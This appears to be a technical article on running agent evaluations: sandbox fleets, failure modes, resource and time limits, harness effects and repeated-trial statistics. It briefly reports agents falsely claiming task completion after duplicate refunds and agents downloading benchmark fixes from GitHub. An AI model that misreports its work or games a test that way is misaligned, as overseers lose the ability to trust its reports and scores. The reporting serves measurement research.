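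The opposite approach is *scaling to zero*, where the fleet runs no sandboxes when there is no work. This works well for an evaluation suite that runs once a night. In production, the first customer after a quiet period has to wait for a cold start, unless the agent can begin its reply without a sandbox, as in Anthropic's redesigned service.

### How much start-up time matters

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared four places to run a coding agent: single containers, hosted sandboxes, containers under Kubernetes and full cloud virtual machines. The hosted sandbox had the fastest cold start, and all five authors work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes.

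The study reports that cold starts varied by a factor of up to 110, but total machine time varied much less. A run of 150 actions took 42.5 seconds on the slowest option and 23.4 seconds on the fastest. For a million runs, the study projects 11,811 hours on the slowest, about 1.8 times the 6,495 hours on the fastest.

The second ratio is much smaller because the agent goes through the cold start once and then carries out 150 actions, which take a similar time in every sandbox. As a hypothetical example, suppose one sandbox starts in 0.2 seconds and another in 22, a 110-fold difference. If both then spend 27 seconds running commands, the totals are 27.2 and 49 seconds, a ratio of 1.8. The differences also depended on the task, and were largest when the sandbox ran only a trivial command. When the set-up included downloading a code repository and running its tests, the gap between the virtual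 machine and the hosted sandbox shrank to about 1.9 times.

Even the factor of 1.8 overstates the difference for a real agent, because the measurements leave out the time the model takes to respond. If the model takes two seconds for each of the 150 actions, both runs grow by 300 seconds and the slower one takes only about 6% longer than the faster one. The 19 seconds still add up over a million runs, but they would rarely determine how long a suite takes.

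Graviet and colleagues ran the same fixed commands on every option and repeated each measurement 100 times, so the comparison is fairly controlled. But they tested only one small Python library and left out optimisations such as downloading images in advance, which an experienced Kubernetes team would probably use. Daytona concedes in its account of a related benchmark that such a team could close much of the gap. The same account gives the Kubernetes total for 10,000 runs as 56 hours in one place and 80 in another, and the time per run it reports supports the 56-hour figure.

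Evidence from outside the company supports this. At Amazon, getting sandboxes for the agents took at most 0.9% of the time in each training step, and getting sandboxes for grading usually took 4.5–6.8% when the fleet created them on demand. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another system for training coding agents, reports that set-up takes little time on average but occasionally takes very long. Those slow cases matter in evaluation because a single one can delay the whole suite.

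### Running a suite on hundreds of machines

Kapoor and colleagues' Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), the project behind the 21,730 test runs described earlier, keeps the agent's software separate from the benchmark's because the two often need conflicting versions of the same libraries. The harness calls the agent through a single function, `run(input)`.

Developers can use the same function to run an agent directly on their own computer with no isolation, in Docker containers for moderate workloads, or on hundreds of Azure virtual machines. For each task, the harness creates a machine, copies in the files, starts the agent and enforces any time limit. It then copies the results and logs back and deletes the machine, so that a forgotten one doesn't keep costing money. The team wrote the Azure part from scratch because it found nothing suitable.

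A *semaphore*, a counter of available permits, limits how many tasks run at the same time. Each task takes a permit before it starts and returns it when it finishes. If there are 250 permits, the 251st task waits until another finishes.

More machines don't always help. Kapoor and colleagues quickly hit model providers' rate limits, and at one point Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier. Some agents silently gave up when they hit a limit, and the harness counted these infrastructure errors as wrong answers.

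### How many sandboxes a team needs

For a test suite, the shortest possible running time depends on whichever is scarcer, sandboxes or model capacity:

minimum time = ⌈N ÷ min(S, Q)⌉ × d

N is the number of trials, S the number of sandboxes, Q the number of agents the model quota can support, and d the length of a trial. The half-brackets mean rounding up.

With 250 sandboxes, a suite of 1,000 trials of 20 minutes each runs in four rounds and needs at least 80 minutes. But if each agent uses 50,000 tokens a minute and the model service allows 5 million a minute, the quota supports only 100 agents at once, and the suite needs ten rounds and 200 minutes. The other 150 sandboxes add cost without shortening the run, so the semaphore should be set to 100.

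Both times are minimums because real trials vary in length. If the quota isn't a problem but one trial in the last round takes an hour, the suite takes two hours instead of 80 minutes. Starting the longest tasks first reduces this risk.

Production has no fixed list of trials, so the calculation starts from the rate at which customers arrive. *Little's law*, a basic result about queues, gives the average number of agents running:

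agents running = arrival rate × average duration

If 10 customers arrive a minute and each session lasts 25 minutes, an average of 250 sessions are open at once. If the model service slows down and sessions stretch to 30 minutes, the average rises to 300, even though customers arrive at the same rate. If the agent spends 15 of the original 25 minutes waiting for the customer, and the fleet suspends its sandbox during that time, only 100 sandboxes need to run at once on average.

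A fleet with exactly 250 sandboxes would be too small about half the time if an average of 250 agents are running. If customers arrive independently at a steady average rate, the number of arrivals in any period and the number of agents running both follow *Poisson distributions*. The standard deviation of the number running is the square root of 250, or about 16, so having enough sandboxes 99% of the time takes roughly 287.

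The same distribution gives the size of the warm pool. Suppose a cold start takes 30 seconds and the fleet begins a replacement whenever a customer takes a sandbox. On average, five customers arrive during those 30 seconds. The chance of 10 or fewer is 98.6%, and the chance of 11 or fewer is 99.5%, so a pool of 11 covers 99% of replacement periods. For 99% of customers to find a sandbox ready, the pool must hold 12, since each new customer needs one on top of those already taken.

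If sandboxes start faster, a smaller pool is enough. If restoring a snapshot takes two seconds, a pool of two covers 99% of replacement periods. Using more software images requires a larger pool, because a warm sandbox can serve only requests for its own image. If the 10 arrivals a minute are spread evenly over 10 images, each image needs a pool of three, or 30 sandboxes in all. Amazon's training runs used between 24 and 88 images each.

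These calculations fail when arrivals come in bursts. At Amazon's average of 1.8 requests a second, a Poisson process would almost never produce 132 in one second. Test suites are bursty because one command starts hundreds of trials, so they depend more on a well-paced queue than on a warm pool.

### When a fleet fails

Bursts and time limits also cause *abandoned sandboxes*. A program requests a sandbox, times out and retries, but the fleet has already accepted the first request. Both sandboxes start, and the first is never used or removed. In a stress test at Amazon, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final clean-up, at least 4,181 more than the agents could have been using. Amazon's service now tracks every accepted request until it finishes, even if the caller has gone, and keeps the late sandbox for the warm pool or deletes it. It also repeats each deletion until Kubernetes confirms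 it. If the whole training job disappears, Kubernetes removes whatever is left.

A lifetime limit is a simpler protection, but it works only if the limit is short. In a comparison by Yan and colleagues, the open-source manager OpenSandbox left sandboxes running after 191 of 215 cancelled requests. Its default limit would have removed them after ten minutes, but Yan and colleagues had set the limit to four hours.

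In a *retry storm*, programs respond to an overloaded service by repeating their requests, which overloads it further. Amazon's team first used a managed sandbox service that allowed 30 stop requests a second. When many sessions ended together, the team's software sent about 117 a second and tried to stop some sessions 8 to 13 times. Later, a burst of unregulated requests on the team's own cluster disrupted other groups' jobs as well.

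The usual remedy is to limit the rate of requests and to wait a random, increasingly long time before each retry. Yan and colleagues tested this by sending 10,000 requests at once to Agent Sandbox, the Kubernetes extension. Agent Sandbox delivered 1,124 usable sandboxes with its default settings, 6,459 with retries, and all 10,000 with both retries and a rate limit. They tried each set-up only once, but the differences are large.

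*Stale snapshots* cause less noticeable problems. Amazon identifies each software image by a fingerprint of its exact contents so that all sandboxes in a run are identical, but an image fixed this way never receives security updates. An image identified by a name such as "latest" does receive them, but a warm pool filled before an update will still contain the old version. Saved agents can also hold permissions that their owner has since withdrawn. When *Agent libOS* (2026) starts a copy from a saved state, it checks the permissions again and removes any that have expired or been revoked. It also discards actions that were waiting to run, because ten copies of an agent saved just before it issued a refund might otherwise issue ten refunds.

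Even a single agent can repeat an action after a failure. Suppose an agent calls a refund tool and the connection breaks before the reply arrives. Checking the account before trying again prevents a duplicate if the first refund has already gone through. But if the first request is still on its way, the agent sees no refund and sends another request, and both go through.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 simulated episodes, many with deliberate faults of this kind. The tasks told the agents to perform each action exactly once. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was lost after a timeout, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of episodes, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, the same models duplicated it in 56% of episodes. When the network delivered one request twice, the figure was 74%, and the agent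 saw no error. These rates apply only after a fault, and faults are much rarer in real use than in the test.

Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take to arrive, because until the first request takes effect, the agent can't tell whether it was lost or is just slow. Waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result 99% of the time when every slow request took 90 seconds. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even waiting an hour gave the right result 84% of the time.

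A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a request. The service carries out only one request with each label, however many copies arrive. When Li added keys to every tool that needed them, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. Replacing the agent harness without adding keys made almost no difference. The remaining duplicates occurred because an agent left the key off its first attempt or changed it for the second. The agent harness can prevent both mistakes by attaching the key itself.

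In 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so only a count of the refunds paid would reveal the mistake.

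## What changes the score besides the model

A fleet's settings can change a test score even when every sandbox starts and stops correctly. Anthropic noticed this when its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* traced the mismatch to how the fleet enforced resource limits.

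### Memory limits

A container has two resource settings. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount the machine reserves for it, and the *kill limit* is the amount at which the system shuts it down. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, and Anthropic's fleet used that amount for both settings. The system therefore shut down any container that went over its memory limit, even for a moment. The leaderboard's provider let containers go over temporarily.

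Anthropic then ran the suite under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. The Claude model, the agent harness and the tasks stayed the same.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | About 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

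Here p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the settings had no real effect. Tripling the resources prevented crashes in 3.7% of trials, but success rose by only about 2 points, which could easily be chance. Most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway, because the agent was exploring and never close to a correct answer. Up to triple the resources, extra memory reduced crashes without making the test measurably easier.

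Above the threefold setting, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4 points. Even if every trial saved from crashing had passed, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from trials that hadn't been crashing. With more memory, agents could install large packages and run heavy test suites that they couldn't before.

In one task, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some models begin by installing the standard Python data-science packages, and under a tight memory limit the sandbox runs out of memory before they start writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in library, which needs far less memory. Two models could therefore rank differently depending on the limit, because a tight one favors using little memory and a generous one favors making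 good use of heavy tools.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the tasks ten times each, and the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern on Terminal-Bench to varying degrees, but Anthropic hasn't rigorously tested models from other companies.

Anthropic advises specifying a guaranteed allocation and a separate, higher kill limit for each task, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, that means a kill limit of three times the recommended amount, so a task that needs 2 GB would be guaranteed 2 GB and killed at 6 GB. In a small test, however, almost any difference will be within noise, and the 2-point rise could be real. Anthropic also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard leads of less than 3 points unless the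 resource settings are known and match.

### How to count crashed trials

Suppose an agent passes 500 of 1,000 trials, fails 442 and crashes in 58, which matches the crash rate under Anthropic's strict setting. Its success rate is 50.0% (500 ÷ 1,000) if the team counts crashes as failures and 53.1% (500 ÷ 942) if the team excludes them.

Dropping the crashes assumes that those trials would have succeeded as often as the rest. In Anthropic's experiment most of them would have failed, so dropping them would have inflated the agent's score. If 10 of the 58 would have passed, the agent would have scored 51.0% had nothing crashed. Dropping crashes also favors agents that crash more. A second agent with 500 passes and 20 crashes would score 51.0% by this method and rank below the first, despite having as many passes.

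Published studies follow different rules for trials that end in errors or are interrupted. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) keeps trials with errors in the total and lists them in a table. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) removes trials lost to infrastructure faults but scores those in which the agent reached a limit on time, steps or output. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can make programs run faster, replaces interrupted runs with new or continued ones. To obtain 768 scored runs, it set aside 215 that failed because of the model service and 108 that the infrastructure cancelled. It counts running out of time or memory as the agent's failure.

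Rerunning a crashed trial is the best option when the cause has nothing to do with the agent, such as an outage at the model provider, but it is misleading when the agent caused the crash. If an agent crashes whenever it installs heavy packages, and the team reruns each crashed trial until it finishes, the score will reflect only the attempts in which the agent didn't install them.

Memory crashes are hard to classify because the agent and the memory limit both contribute. Blaming the agent is reasonable when it uses five times the recommended memory, but less so when a momentary spike kills a sandbox with no headroom. A team should decide how to score these crashes before the run, apply the same rule to every agent, and publish the number of each kind of error so that readers can recalculate the score under another rule.

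Some faults produce no error message. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes interactive tests in which grading starts only when the agent or the simulated user ends the conversation in a particular way. An agent harness that ends it differently may never trigger the grader, and most systems store a missing grade as a failure. In the refund example, the agent could return Mei Davis's $54.04 and still score 0. A separate status for "no grade" would make this fault visible.

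### Time limits and slow services

Time limits can affect scores even more than memory does. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that timeouts accounted for more than half of the failed trials on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a repaired version of the suite, and for about 68% with some agent harnesses. Most of the score gap between harnesses came from speed rather than ability. A longer limit closed a 20-point gap between harnesses running GPT-5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap to 5 points with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

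Speed is an advantage in a product, so a time limit can be a fair part of a test. But the time an agent takes also depends on the model service and the network. Suppose a task allows 15 minutes and the agent calls the model 120 times. If each response takes 4 seconds, the agent has 7 minutes left to run commands. If the service is busy and each response takes 6 seconds, the agent has only 3 minutes left and can no longer finish a compilation that takes 5 minutes.

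*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) gives evidence of this from Terminal-Bench 2 logs. Slow responses and retries used up the agents' time. Sandboxes running at once shared network bandwidth, which slowed the downloads that nearly every task needs, so running more trials in parallel to save time may lower the score. Removing the limits on memory and agent time raised success by 5 to 10 points, with most of the gain coming from a handful of tasks, such as training a text classifier. The study removed both limits together, so the figure doesn't separate their effects.

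Anthropic has seen pass rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model service, though it hasn't measured the effect. It suggests running a suite at several times and on several days. A team comparing two agents can also alternate their trials so that a slow hour affects both.

When a task's resource limits prove too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raise them to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the graders need, or higher if that comes closer to what the task's author first proposed. Task authors had originally based the limits on their own resource use, and 29% of the 28 tasks that needed repair had problems of this kind. This rule ensures that the reference solution fits within the limits, but a different valid approach may still need more time.

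### Models that change behind the same name

Most teams reach a model through an endpoint, an address where their software sends requests. The provider can replace the model at that address without changing the model name. Kapoor and colleagues found that Together AI, which hosts open models, switched its DeepSeek R1 endpoint to a newer version on the day that version was released. Scores from before and after the switch therefore come from different models under the same name.

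Numerical precision can change too. A provider can store a model's weights in fewer bits, which makes the model cheaper to run but rounds the weights more coarsely and can alter its answers. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to other providers, could by default send one call to a 4-bit version of a model and the next to an 8-bit version. An agent makes many calls in a trial, so a single trial could use both versions.

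Settings with the same name can differ between providers. Kapoor and colleagues used a software library that translated "high" reasoning effort into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. OpenAI didn't disclose what "high" meant for its models, so nobody could tell whether both companies' models had the same reasoning limit.

These examples date from 2025, but the remedies still apply. A team can request a dated model version where one exists, fix the provider and precision, or host an open model itself, as Liu and Han did with two of their seven models. If none of this is possible, the safest comparison is to rerun the old agent alongside the new one, because a score saved three months ago may come from a model the provider no longer serves.

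### How much the agent harness matters

The agent harness is the largest part of the set-up that teams routinely change. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests of 2025 models, agent harnesses built for one benchmark usually beat a general-purpose one. They won 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On a web-browsing test, Claude models did better with an agent harness called Browser-Use, and OpenAI's models with one called SeeAct.

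*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a much narrower change, using a model that could read only 20,480 tokens at a time. One version of the harness gave the model the full conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as space ran out and stepped in when the agent stalled or repeated itself. The model solved 43 of the 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Few deployed agents work in so little space, so the usual benefit is probably smaller.

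Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the agent harness often matters more than the model when the models are about equally good and the tasks are long. They ran three models with three agent harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, twice each. The minimal harness had no retries and kept the whole history. The improved harness added retries, shorter tool descriptions and a compressed history. The full harness also checked its own work and could return to an earlier state.

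| Success rate (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

They compare two averages. One is the variance along each row, which shows how much the agent harness changes a given model's score. The other is the variance down each column, which shows how much the model matters with a given agent harness:

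average row variance ÷ average column variance = 18.48 ÷ 2.37 = 7.8

This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses were in the grid, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that 7.8 isn't a universal figure. They chose models that scored almost the same on a public leaderboard and designed the agent harnesses to be very different. A grid with one weak model and three similar harnesses would give the opposite result.

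The column variance also combines the effect of the model with the *interaction*, the extent to which an agent harness suits some models better than others. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of medical tasks, separates the two. When its method is applied to the nine scores above, the agent harness accounts for 88% of the variance, the model for 3% and the interaction for just under 10%. The interaction is large enough that each model ranks first with one of the three agent harnesses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count six ranking reversals in nine comparisons, but three of them depend on a lead of half a point, which is one trial out of 200.

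Liu and Han tested whether changing the agent harness matters more than rerunning the same one. They ran seven models with Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a very simple harness with a single command-line tool. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the median share of tasks whose outcome changed was 13%, both when they switched harnesses and when they reran the same one. On a larger set of 447 tasks, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between harnesses in eight of twelve comparisons. Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 93.1% and 95.1% with all three harnesses.

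In one exception, OpenCode trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached the output limit. In another, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

The two studies' results differ partly because Liu and Han used finished products, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues deliberately built a weak, minimal agent harness and stopped every agent after 50 steps. In their logs, the minimal harness often found a plausible fix but ran out of steps, so the step limit caused some of its deficit. A poor connection between harness and benchmark can also produce a large gap. Liu and Han cite a study in which one agent harness scored 19.1% with a basic adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Competent, properly connected agent harnesses seem to differ little on average, but a bad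 match with a particular model or test can lower the score by far more than a model upgrade would raise it.

### One agent harness for all, or several

A *locked-harness* design runs every model with the same agent harness. It is simple and gives a clear ranking, but the ranking applies only to that harness. The harness may also favour models whose developers trained them to work in a similar way.

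This objection became a public dispute over ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test set in unfamiliar game-like environments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the official agent harness. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes the low score to the harness discarding the model's reasoning after each action and cutting off old parts of the conversation. OpenAI trains and deploys its models to keep their reasoning and summarise long conversations. ARC Prize, which runs the test, replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

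Discarding the reasoning handicaps a model trained to rely on it, so the official set-up wasn't neutral. But if every company uses its own agent harness, the ranking also measures how much engineering went into each harness. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard agent harness and 99.9% with one that preserves its reasoning between requests. Publishing both scores is better than choosing one, because readers can see how well the model does under common conditions and in a set-up that suits it.

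A *factorial* design varies the model and the agent harness separately, so it can measure the interaction that a locked design hides. The smallest version has two of each, with the tasks, sandboxes, graders and limits unchanged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, ran a much larger one, and four of its results show why the design is useful. These are average success rates over four attempts at each of 45 SWE-bench tasks:

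| Model | Codex CLI | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 36.1% | 32.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 30.6% | 62.8% |

A test locked to Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, would put DeepSeek 5.6 points ahead of MiniMax, while the same test with OpenCode would put MiniMax 30.6 points ahead. Switching from Codex CLI to OpenCode lowers DeepSeek's score by 3.9 points and raises MiniMax's by 32.2, so the better agent harness depends on the model. With 45 tasks, DeepSeek's small lead could be due to chance, but MiniMax's large lead is much harder to explain that way.

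Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found no combination of model and agent harness that was best on every task. Their system, described in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, can pair nine agent harnesses with 23 benchmarks.

A factorial design needs more trials than a locked test. Zhang, Xu and colleagues ran 1,800 trials for their three-by-three grid, while a locked test of the same models would have taken 600. But the whole grid cost only $216, so most teams can afford a small one. A company that wants to know whether its own product works needs neither design, because it can test the model and agent harness together, as customers will use them. It needs to separate them when it wants to choose a new model or find out which of the two caused an improvement.

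### Tracing a failure to the model or the agent harness

Comparing scores can show that a model and harness work badly together, but not why. *When Agents Fail* first separates success from *valid completion*, meaning that the agent stopped normally and left something for the grader to assess. A harness with more valid completions can still score much lower. On ClawMark, a test of workflows that last several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 completed every attempt validly with Codex CLI but scored 12 out of 100. With DeepAgents, another harness, it completed 53% of attempts validly and scored 59.

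A single failure can have more than one cause. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to request a payment in a simulated app. The model left out the recipient's email address. The agent harness suppressed the resulting error, recorded the step as a success and let the agent declare the task complete. The model made the first mistake but might have corrected it if the agent harness had reported the error.

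The researchers built a system that links each step of a transcript to the code or prompt behind it. Its choice of the step that caused the failure matched human labels in 85% of cases, compared with 55% when it had only the raw transcript. The labels covered only 80 failed trials, and people can disagree about the cause in cases like the missing address.

A more direct test is to repair the agent harness, keep the model and run the tasks again. Across four benchmarks, an automated system's repairs raised the scores of GPT-5 mini, an older model, by 6.3 to 18.4 points on tasks that the system hadn't used to find the faults. On one of these benchmarks, four other models gained 5.5 to 9.5 points with the agent harness repaired for GPT-5 mini, and 14.5 to 17.7 points with repairs made specifically for them. Part of the improvement therefore came from fixing faults that affected every model,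 and the rest from adapting the agent harness to a particular model.

### What a run must record

*Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that a study can attribute a difference to the model or the agent harness only if it identifies both. A product name isn't enough to identify a harness, because popular agent harnesses put out more than two releases a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite. Liu and Han used several releases of Claude Code in their own runs, and they list them.

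The record should also include what network access the agents had. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and in 71% of the trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and blocked all connections except the one to the model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues propose a standard disclosure form for the agent harness. The list below combines the form's main items with the other settings that can change a score.

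| Part of the run | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, numerical precision, reasoning effort, output limit and sampling settings |
| Agent harness | Exact release, prompts, tools, permissions, context limit, treatment of old messages, and rules for retrying and stopping |
| Tasks and graders | Version of the suite, excluded tasks, version of each grader, and the model and prompt behind any model judge or simulated user |
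| Sandbox | Fingerprint of the software image, guaranteed allocation, kill limit, disk space and network access |
| Limits | Time per task and per step, maximum number of steps and any token budget |
| Schedule | Dates and times, trials per task, number of trials running at once and any rate limits reached |
| Errors | Number of each kind, missing grades, reruns, and the rule for counting them |

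## Measuring success over repeated trials

An agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time, even when a team fixes every setting in that record. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much this variation changes a score. They ran three open models with two agent harnesses on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination ran ten times at its usual *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token, and ten times at temperature 0, where the model always picks the token it rates most likely, for a total of 60,000 trials.

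Across ten identical runs, the gap between the best and worst scores was 2.2 points for the steadiest set-up and 6.0 points for the least steady. This gap grows with the number of runs, so the standard deviation is a better guide. It ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points across set-ups, with a median of 1.5. At that median, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2), so a reported gain of 2 points may be luck. Current models solve over 90% of these tasks, which leaves their scores less room to vary, but their scores vary a good deal on harder suites.

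### Why temperature 0 doesn't help

At temperature 0, the scores varied at least as much. A model server processes many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change how the hardware rounds its sums. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, which considers varying server load the main reason identical requests get different outputs. The rounding rarely matters, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the agent writes afterwards builds on that token.

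In one task, Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a web framework. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the second "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the file's syntax. The second searched the whole folder, found the right place and passed.

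Server software can remove this source of variation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes outputs repeatable but runs about 34% slower on average. Repeatable runs help with debugging, but each one still measures only one of the paths the agent could take, and rewording the prompt slightly could lead to another.

Lowering the temperature also changes the agent. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its usual temperature and 20.4% at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against using temperature to reduce noise. At temperature 0, a model that would get a true-or-false question right 60% of the time gets it right every time, and one that would get it right 40% of the time gets it wrong every time. This turns variation between trials into variation between questions, which extra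 trials can't average out. A team should test at the temperature it uses in deployment.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

Three measures describe repeated trials. *pass@1* is the probability that a single trial succeeds, *pass@k* the probability that at least one of k trials of a task succeeds, and *pass^k* the probability that all k succeed. If a task's true success rate is p:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

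pass^k = p^k

A team doesn't know p. It has c successes in n trials, and estimates the two measures from those:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a.

Suppose the refund agent passes Mei Davis's task in four of five trials, and k is 3. There are C(5, 3) = 10 ways to choose three of the five trials. Only one trial failed, so every choice contains a success, and pass@3 is 1 − 0 ÷ 10 = 1.0. Four of the choices leave out the failed trial, so pass^3 is 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4.

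*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) shows that cubing the observed success rate (here 80%, which gives 0.51) overestimates pass^3 on average, because a lucky result raises the cube by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it. For an agent whose true success rate is 80%, cubing the rate observed in five trials gives 0.585 on average, while the true pass^3 is 0.512. The formulas above have no such bias, but five trials still give only a rough estimate. For example, an agent with an estimated pass@3 of 1.0 might still fail three times in a row.

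To find pass^k for a suite, a team has to calculate it for each task and then average the results. Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that succeeds 75% of the time and therefore passes three trials in a row 42% of the time. This calculation is correct for a single task, or for tasks of equal difficulty. If a suite has two tasks with success rates of 100% and 50%, the average success rate is still 75%, but pass^3 is 100% for one task and 12.5% for the other, an average of 56%.

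With real agents the error can be very large. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 trials at each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of trials. Raising that to the 20th power predicts a pass^20 of 0.03%, but the model passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4% of trials, only 9 points fewer, but its pass^20 was 17.6%.

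The similar names pass@k and pass^k cause mistakes even in the research literature. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) repeats an old τ-bench result as 61% pass@1 and 25% pass@8. That is impossible because extra attempts cannot lower pass@k, and the second figure is actually pass^8.

### Which measure suits which product

pass@k suits a product that can try several times and recognise a success. A coding agent can write five fixes and keep one that passes the project's tests. Without a trustworthy check, the extra attempts are worth little, because nobody knows which of the five to keep. If a developer expects the first fix to work, pass@1 is the right measure.

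Anthropic recommends pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the same service every time. A refund agent can't make five attempts on a live account and keep the best. But the share of customers who get a wrong result depends on pass@1. If pass@1 is 75% on a realistic mix of requests, about 250 of 1,000 customers get a wrong result, however the failures are spread. Pass^k adds information about whether the failures are concentrated in certain kinds of request. If nearly all of them involve exchanges, the shop can send exchanges to its staff, but it can't do this if any request might fail.

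An agent can also improve on one measure but not on another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B further on tasks of this kind, which raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. Milletarì and Kundu compared the two versions and found no statistically significant difference in pass@5 or pass@20. The training apparently made the model succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes. This would help a customer-service product, but a product that makes five attempts and can check them would gain little.

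### Error bars when trials share a task

A score needs a *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For n independent trials with success rate p, it is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If an agent tries 400 tasks once each and passes 80% of them, its pass rate has a standard error of 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 76% to 84%.

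The formula assumes that every trial is a separate piece of evidence about the work the agent will meet. Twenty trials of one refund task reveal a lot about that task and little about other customers' requests. For a suite with the same number of trials per task, the variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts:

variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task ÷ trials per task) ÷ number of tasks

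More trials per task reduce only the second part. More tasks reduce both. In an example from Miller, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which makes the variance between tasks 1/12 and the average variance within a task 1/6. With a budget of 400 trials, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Trials per task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 100 | 4 | 3.5 points |
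| 20 | 20 | 6.8 points |

Treating all 400 trials as independent gives an error bar of 2.5 points in every row. Milletarì and Kundu simulated the bottom row and got 2.5 points with this naive method and 7.3 with the correct one, which is nearly three times as large. Miller found a ratio just as large in real data, on a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an estimate that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

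The team can easily calculate the standard error correctly by averaging each task's trials and using the spread of those averages. Li and colleagues use a *bootstrap*, which also works for more complicated measures. A program draws 507 tasks at random from the original 507, allowing repeats, keeps all 20 trials of each, and recalculates the score. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the scores form the interval.

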